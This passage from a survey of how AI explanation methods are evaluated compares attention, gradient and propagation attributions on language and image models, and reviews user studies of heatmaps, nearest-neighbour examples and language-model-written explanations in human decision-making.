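A less artificial approach is to plant a cause in the training data and let the network learn it. The analyst can add a small mark to most training images of one class. If adding the mark to a new image changes the prediction, the network has learned to rely on the mark, and a faithful explanation should reveal this. An attribution map could do so by shading the mark, and a ranking of training examples could do so by returning images that have the mark but otherwise look nothing like the input.

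*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) compared these two kinds of explanation and a third based on human-defined concepts. None was effective when the user didn't already know what the shortcut was, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Attribution maps could also suggest a shortcut in networks that hadn't learned one. Finding an unknown shortcut is a harder and more realistic test than checking whether a map covers a mark whose position the analyst already knows.

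When a method is tested on a network with known causes, failing is stronger evidence about how it will do on ordinary models than passing is. A method that fails on a simple network where the right answer is certain can't be reliable for every network, and a user would need a reason to trust it on a more complicated one. Passing is weaker evidence because the test networks differ from ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones, and they tested no transformers. Their colour detectors also respond to one exact value and fall to zero on either side of it, so the gradient at that value isn't well defined. A network trained on a planted shortcut is closer to normal, but the shortcut is usually stronger and simpler than the mixture of evidence behind an ordinary prediction. The network may also use features that nobody planted, and a map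 that highlights them could then be right and still lose points.

### Language models against random rankings

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They kept the highest-ranked fifth of the tokens in each text, removed the rest, and measured how much of the prediction survived. Their scale sets the score for an empty text at 0 and the original score at 1. In their example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" has a 0.78 probability of being positive, an empty text has 0.50, and "gorgeous seductive" alone has 0.72:

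$$\frac{0.72-0.50}{0.78-0.50}=0.79$$

They repeated this with 50 random selections of the same number of words. If the explanation's words do better than 46 of them, its win rate is 92 per cent. A useless explanation would have a win rate of about 50 per cent. The test measures sufficiency, so it doesn't show whether the prediction would fail without those words.

The table gives win rates in per cent for four of the models, with attention first and gradients second. The tasks are classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2) and full reviews (IMDB), natural language inference (e-SNLI), and identifying the topic of news stories (AG News).

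| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) | 60.6 / 56.0 | 44.0 / 42.6 | 64.0 / 29.5 | 70.8 / 48.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 53.2 / 42.4 | 71.3 / 68.6 | 86.4 / 83.7 | 56.0 / 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 53.2 / 46.0 | 52.5 / 47.4 | 85.2 / 97.2 | 47.5 / 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 68.4 / 55.4 | 94.9 / 91.4 | 77.3 / 53.9 | 62.2 / 55.1 |

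Attention did better than gradients in every case except Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI. Across all seven models, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than random, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. The gradient maps often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a". These results go against the usual advice to prefer gradients, at least for plain gradients in this test.

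The result can change if the analyst replaces the unwanted words instead of deleting them. Basu and Chakraborty replaced them with random words from other texts in the dataset, excluding any replacements that point to a label. This keeps the text at its normal length, but it still isn't normal prose.

| Case | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
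| Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI, gradients | 97.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2 on IMDB, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention slightly beat gradients when words were deleted but was worse than random when they were replaced. On long reviews, most models did better with replacement, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long review damages it badly. The 44-point drop is the most extreme case. In 5 of 28 comparisons for attention, changing the method of removal moved the win rate across 55 per cent, the level at which Basu and Chakraborty start to count a result as positive evidence. When they replaced words with a special "unknown" token in GPT-2, attention's win rate on 100 film-review sentences fell from 59.8 to 12.9 per cent.

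One recommendation is to report results from at least two ways of removing words and to treat a large gap between the results as uncertainty about the explanation. Agreement is reassuring, but these tests all measure sufficiency (whether the remaining words are enough to produce the original prediction), so they could miss the same problem.

The wording of the prompt matters too. On e-SNLI, gradients in GPT-2 had a win rate of 14.7 per cent with one prompt and 68.6 per cent with another. GPT-2 was right about a third of the time with either prompt, which is no better than guessing among three labels, so some of the difference may arise because the model had hardly learned the task.

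### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan found a different flaw in tests that use the sizes of the scores. Some of these tests keep each token with a probability equal to its score, so a method with high scores everywhere keeps more of the text. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average and attention kept 17. Random scores looked better than attention on sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.052, because they kept more of the review.

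Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the text:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 keep half of a two-word text on average. Squaring them to 0.81 and 0.01 lowers that average to 41 per cent. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and report the area under the resulting curve. They measure the change in the model's whole next-token probability distribution and divide it by the change from blanking the entire input.

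They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on two sets of film reviews, the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, and two text-generation tasks. In their version of sufficiency, attention and plain gradients were nearly level (0.493 and 0.500 for one model, 0.461 and 0.467 for the other), and both clearly beat random scores. In their version of comprehensiveness, where higher is also better, gradients had a large lead for one of the models. One dataset accounts for all of it:

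| Comprehensiveness for that model | Attention | Plain gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over five datasets | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| BoolQ alone | 1.57 | 2.22 | 1.89 |
| Average over the other four | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The BoolQ figures exceed 1 because removing part of the input changed the output more than blanking all of it. Without BoolQ, attention does slightly better than gradients. For the other model, attention scored 0.507 and gradients 0.490, compared with 0.499 for random scores, so neither method did much better than chance. On the film-review sentences, random scores did better than both attention and plain gradients in both models.

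Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average comprehensiveness for both models. For the model in the table, its lead also depends on BoolQ, since its average over the other four datasets is 0.55, below attention's. Huang and Chan note that most methods beat random scores only when they keep more than half of the text. They don't know whether the tasks need that much context or the methods rank the most important words badly.

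### Propagating the output back to tokens and components

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) report a much larger advantage for attention over gradients in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They ranked the tokens, replaced the vectors of the top ones with zeros, and recorded the probability of the correct next token. They then kept only the top tokens and recorded the probability again. The total below is the area under the curve for keeping the top tokens minus the area under the curve for removing them, so higher is better. The model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the tasks are completing factual statements (Known 1000), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and judging film reviews (IMDB).

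| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Attention, averaged | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Averaged attention beats every gradient method on all three tasks. The lead is large over plain gradients but small over integrated gradients on IMDB. SQuAD may suit attention particularly well, because the model has to find an answer that is usually in one short part of the passage. Rollout does far worse than a simple average, so how attention compares with gradients depends on which method of each type is used.

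Huang and Chan used the same Llama model as Jantsch and colleagues and also tested IMDB reviews, but found a much smaller gap between attention and gradients. They used only the last layer's attention, zeroed tokens at random in proportion to their scores, and looked at the whole output distribution. Jantsch and colleagues removed a fixed number of top tokens and looked at one token's probability. An analyst choosing between attention and gradients should therefore compare them on their own model and task, removing tokens in a way that resembles the changes they care about.

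Jantsch and colleagues developed the best method in the table, layer-wise target propagation. It starts from the vector that the model uses to compute the correct token's logit and passes it backwards through the network with altered rules, much as layer-wise relevance propagation does. At each layer, it divides the credit between the content that moves through the network and the parts that control that movement, such as queries and keys. An equal split worked well in their trials on Known 1000, and they used it throughout.

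The same backward pass also scores attention heads and individual neurons. On Known 1000, its total for these components was 123.50, compared with 81.39 for attribution patching, a gradient method, and 92.77 for ranking heads by the size of their activations. Totals can exceed 100 because leaving out components that work against the correct answer makes the model more confident than it was originally. On a second task, in which the model must name the correct one of two people, ranking heads by activation size did better, with 92.92 against 86.87. Jantsch and colleagues attribute this partly to explaining a logit, which misses components that help by lowering the logits of wrong answers.

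Zeroing a component can disturb a network, just as deleting a word can. Jantsch and colleagues therefore compared their scores on the two-person task with activation patching, which overwrites one head's output at a time and measures the effect. The two methods shared 14 of their 20 highest-scoring heads. The rank correlation over all 1,024 heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise. Among the heads that had an effect, the correlation was 0.905.

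## How explanations affect people's decisions

The tests in the previous section measure how well an explanation describes a model. An explanation could pass all of them and still not help a doctor notice that a diagnosis is wrong, so researchers have to run experiments with people to find out whether it helps.

### Measuring whether an explanation helps

In a typical experiment, people see an input and a model's prediction and decide whether to accept it. All but a control group also see an explanation. If both groups do equally well, the explanation didn't improve the decisions, even if people liked it.

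Overall accuracy depends on three numbers:

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

Suppose an explanation makes people accept more predictions, both right and wrong. They accept 90 per cent of right predictions instead of 80, but reject only 50 per cent of wrong ones instead of 60. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, the share of predictions that people judge correctly rises from 78 to 86 per cent. If the model is right half the time, that share stays at 70 per cent, and if it is right 30 per cent of the time, the share falls from 66 to 62 per cent. The same explanation can look helpful or harmful depending on how many errors the researchers put in the test, so they need to report the acceptance rate for right predictions and the rejection rate for wrong ones separately.

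Explanations can make people rely on a model more without improving their decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people follow its predictions more often. Much of the increase occurred when the predictions were wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change.

Ratings of trust or satisfaction sometimes agree with performance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60 per cent of the time. People who saw explanations written by a language model agreed with 89.2 per cent of the model's right answers and answered correctly on 47.5 per cent of the questions it got wrong, for an overall accuracy of 72.5 per cent. People who saw only the predictions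 reached 48.5 per cent. People also rated the explanations more favourably, but the researchers could tell that the ratings matched performance only because they had also measured accuracy.

### Heatmaps against nearest neighbours

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared heatmaps with nearest training examples in an experiment with 320 lay users recruited online. Of these, 161 judged a ResNet-34's labels for ImageNet photographs, and 159 judged the same network's labels for photographs of 120 dog breeds.

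Every user saw the photograph, the predicted label and the network's confidence. The control group saw nothing else. Each of the other groups also saw one of these:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score as high as possible;
- a heatmap from a salient-object detector, a separate network that marks the most prominent object and never consults the classifier;
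- the three nearest training images from the predicted class.

For each dataset, the researchers chose 150 photographs that the network had classified correctly, 150 that it had misclassified, and 150 adversarial images, which they had altered slightly to make the network fail. The table gives average accuracy per user on this controlled set.

| What users saw | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
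| Confidence alone | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Confidence and salient-object map | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Confidence and three neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, neighbours were significantly better than Grad-CAM and the salient-object map. The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from one another, and Nguyen and colleagues report that neighbours were not significantly better than confidence alone. On dog breeds, neighbours and extremal perturbation were significantly worse than confidence alone. Grad-CAM was not, so only one of the two attribution methods provides evidence that heatmaps harmed decisions about dogs.

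Two thirds of the labels in the controlled set were wrong, so a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent. All five dog groups scored lower. The participants didn't know how many labels were wrong, but the comparison shows how readily they accepted wrong labels for breeds they couldn't recognise.

The results for the photographs without adversarial changes show what the explanations did:

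| What users saw | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 85.62% | 60.80% | 75.14% | 41.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.14% | 59.38% | 77.85% | 39.47% |
| Three neighbours | 89.28% | 63.33% | 79.56% | 33.01% |

Grad-CAM made people slightly more willing to accept any label. On ImageNet, neighbours helped people both accept correct labels and reject wrong ones, but on dogs they mainly increased acceptance. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this difference to the neighbours' appearance. If the network calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, three photographs of lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks. If it confuses two similar breeds of dog, the neighbours look almost the same as the dog being classified, and a lay user takes that as confirmation. A heatmap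 usually highlights the main object whether the label is right or wrong.

On ImageNet photographs where the network's confidence was between 40 and 60 per cent, users did best with Grad-CAM, not nearest neighbours. They were right 75.24 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM and 71.11 per cent with neighbours. About 63 per cent of the photographs in this group that users got wrong with neighbours had debatable ImageNet labels, so some of those answers may have been reasonable.

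Eleven doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision then did the ImageNet task. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.67 per cent, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.00 per cent. The difference is large, but the evidence for it is weak. A t-test calculated from the reported averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.09 if it allows for the groups' unequal spread, and about 0.05 if it assumes equal spread. No expert group saw confidence alone, so the result also doesn't show whether either explanation helped.

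### What the 2021 experiment didn't compare

The neighbours came only from the predicted class, so users never saw a closer image from another class, which might have been the best evidence of an error. The conclusion that neighbours hurt decisions about dogs applies to this restricted version of the method.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful. The main experiment's results therefore apply to Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation, and can't show how well people decide with gradient attributions in general. The pilot also helped the neighbour method by letting the researchers choose the network layer whose neighbours worked best.

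Before each ImageNet question, all users saw a short definition of the predicted class and three random training images from it. The neighbour group did better than people who had already seen examples of the class, so the choice of examples may have mattered as well as their presence.

### From the controlled set to ordinary photographs

The controlled set also made the network's confidence less informative than usual. A third of the unaltered photographs were "easy", meaning that the network was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Another third were "hard", meaning that it was either right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, so the confidence score would have misled a user who trusted it. Hard photographs are rare in practice.

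Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated accuracy on ordinary photographs, weighting each group of images by how often it occurs in the full dataset. They compared the users with an automatic rule that accepts a label whenever the confidence exceeds a fixed threshold.

On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.79 per cent of the time, and users shown only the model's confidence were right 84.79 per cent of the time. Users shown Grad-CAM, the best heatmap, scored 88.77 per cent, and those shown neighbours did about as well. Grad-CAM therefore added about four points on these ordinary photographs, after adding almost nothing on the controlled set. On dogs, the rule scored 81.14 per cent, and users shown confidence alone or a heatmap did worse than the rule. Users shown neighbours scored highest, at 82.88 per cent, although neighbours had been among the worst explanations on the controlled set.

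The reversal follows from the formula at the start of this section. The network labels about 71 per cent of ordinary dog photographs correctly with high confidence. Users shown neighbours accepted 97.46 per cent of these labels, while users shown only confidence accepted 86.67 per cent. That difference adds 7.7 points to the neighbour group's weighted score, more than offsetting the wrong labels the group accepted. The weighted figures are more relevant to someone who wants the most correct decisions overall. If the job is to catch the network's mistakes, the share of wrong labels rejected matters more, and neighbours lowered that share on dogs.

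### Localisation scores as a substitute for users

Many researchers check whether a heatmap covers the labelled object instead of running user studies. Nguyen and colleagues tested three such scores: the overlap between the heatmap and a hand-drawn box, whether that overlap exceeds one half, and whether the heatmap's highest point falls inside the box. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the scores' correlations with users' accuracy were 0.22, 0.15 and 0.21. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for extremal perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

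These correlations probably understate the true relationship somewhat, because only about two people judged each image with each explanation, so the accuracy for a single image is very noisy. The analysis covers only correctly classified photographs, so it doesn't show whether good localisation helps people spot errors. It also doesn't cover the automatic removal scores from the previous section. Even so, it gives no support for choosing a heatmap method by its localisation score when the aim is to help users.

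In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared eleven image networks and found that in most comparisons the larger ones didn't produce better-localised explanation maps. They define explanation quality as agreement with an annotated region and make no claim about usefulness to people.

### Changing which neighbours people see

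In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) extended the explanation beyond the predicted class by showing the nearest training image from each of the network's most probable classes. If the network classifies a bird as a Caspian tern, the user also sees images of the other species it might be.

In one study, volunteers from the researchers' own institution each judged 30 predictions on photographs from a set covering 200 bird species. One group of 33 saw five neighbouring training examples from the predicted class, and another of 27 saw one from each of the five most probable classes.

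| | Neighbours from the predicted class | Neighbours from five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |

Showing several classes more than doubled the share of errors that people caught, but it also made them reject more correct predictions. Part of the ten-point gain in overall accuracy arose because the first group happened to see wrong predictions in 53 per cent of trials and the second group in 50 per cent. If half the predictions had been wrong for both groups, the gain would have been about eight points.

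The gain also depends on the experiment's artificially high error rate. The classifier was right on 88.59 per cent of the full test set. If people behaved the same way at that rate, overall accuracy would be about 83 per cent with neighbours from the predicted class and 76 per cent with neighbours from five classes. The second kind gives higher accuracy only if the classifier is wrong more than about 29 per cent of the time. This calculation isn't enough to decide which kind to show, because people might behave differently when errors are rare, and a missed error may do far more harm than a needless rejection. But the reported improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. The experiment also had no group without neighbours.

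Researchers can also choose more typical examples from within the predicted class. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) asked 98 English speakers to judge a network's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Half of the 36 readings were wrong. Everyone saw three training images of the predicted digit. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours, and the other saw images chosen because they resembled a typical example of the digit in the regions that matter most for recognising it.

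| | Ordinary neighbours | Feature-guided neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Rated correctness of wrong predictions (1 to 5, low is good) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rated correctness of right predictions (1 to 5, high is good) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share of correct judgements | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Seconds per item | 15.7 | 12.9 |

Unlike the five-class neighbours, the feature-guided ones helped people doubt wrong predictions without making them doubt right ones. The effect was modest, and the digits were clean, centred images, much simpler than photographs. Ratings of helpfulness, trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups, so ratings alone wouldn't have shown the improvement.

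### Heatmaps and reliance on the model

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether explanations help people predict when a model will succeed. They recruited 180 people from a psychology department's pool of volunteers and divided them into nine groups. Eight groups saw different kinds of explanation while they learned how a bird classifier behaved, and the ninth saw only its predictions. Each person then judged which images the classifier would get right. Akula and Zhu use "reliance" to mean how accurately people made these judgments, not how often they followed the classifier.

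None of the five heatmap explanations produced significantly better reliance than no explanation. Two other kinds of explanation did better than the heatmaps. One was based on concepts such as stripes, and the other showed what change to the image would have changed the prediction. On a scale from 0 to 9, users rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 and that of the other two above 7.

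The paper's title is misleading because the experiment didn't test attention weights. The five "attention" methods were Grad-CAM, its predecessor CAM, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and SmoothGrad, all applied to a convolutional network. The results are therefore evidence about attribution heatmaps on images. Each group had only about 20 people, so the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

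### Highlighted words

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) used real attention weights in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*. They trained a transformer to sort medical abstracts by type of study and highlighted words by the last layer's attention, averaged over heads. Five medical experts each labelled 200 abstracts and rated how helpful the highlights were. The highest average rating for the highlights was around 3 out of 5, while the experts rated the model's predicted probability above 4 on average.

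The design of the highlights affected the ratings. For systematic reviews, experts gave an average rating of 2.58 when darker backgrounds showed the weights and 1.75 when bars under the words showed them. Researchers who test only one design could therefore mistake a dislike of it for a fault in the weights. Five experts are a small sample, even with 1,000 labelled abstracts. The results cover ratings and workload, but not whether the highlights led to more accurate labels.

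A study of fake reviews has a similar gap. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they judge whether a review is genuine. They then prompted a language model to explain a classifier's labels in those terms, for instance by referring to personal detail or a plausible emotional tone. In a comparison with 166 participants, these explanations got better ratings for understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions than word highlights from layer-wise relevance propagation.

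Naveed and colleagues argue that highlights are poorly suited to this task because genuine and fake reviews use much the same words. The highlighted words may reflect statistical patterns the classifier learned that mean nothing to a reader. People therefore have good reason to find the highlights unhelpful, but the ratings don't show that the written explanations would help people catch more of the classifier's mistakes. A persuasive explanation of a wrong label could make people less likely to notice the mistake.

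The 2021 image study cites several earlier experiments with text in which highlighted words did help people classify reviews or answer questions more accurately. It also cites Bansal and colleagues, who found that such gains arose because explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right.

### Why usefulness and faithfulness can differ

An explanation can improve decisions without containing any information about the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to detect deceptive texts. Nearest examples and LIME heatmaps both improved their decisions, and so did heatmaps that highlighted words at random, which can't be faithful to the model. The random highlights may have helped by making the model look more credible, because following a model more often improves decisions if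 it is better at the task than the person.

In the 2021 image study, users did about as well on the controlled set with salient-object maps, which don't use the classifier, as with Grad-CAM. Feature-guided neighbours also explain less about the individual prediction than they seem to. The published ranking formula compares each training image with a typical example of the predicted digit and doesn't include the new image. Unless an earlier step narrows down the candidates by similarity, two different images that the network classifies as the same digit would get the same three examples. Those examples can still help by showing someone who doesn't know the script what the digit should look like, as a page from a Kannada textbook might.

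A faithful explanation describes the model correctly, but it can still be useless if it tells readers nothing they can act on. Suppose a network distinguishes two breeds by the shape of the head, and a heatmap correctly highlights the head. A lay user who doesn't know how the heads differ can't use this to check the label. An attribution that highlights "terrible" in a short film review doesn't help either, because the reader has already noticed the word. *Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests first testing what people can do without an explanation, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

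How to test an explanation depends on what it will be used for. If a hospital wants radiologists to catch more of a classifier's mistakes, an experiment with radiologists gives the most direct evidence of whether an explanation helps, even if the best aid is a set of reference scans that has little to do with the classifier's computation. But if an auditor wants to know whether the classifier relies on a watermark in the corner of the scans, that experiment wouldn't answer the question. A map that always highlights the lungs might improve radiologists' decisions, but it would never reveal the watermark.
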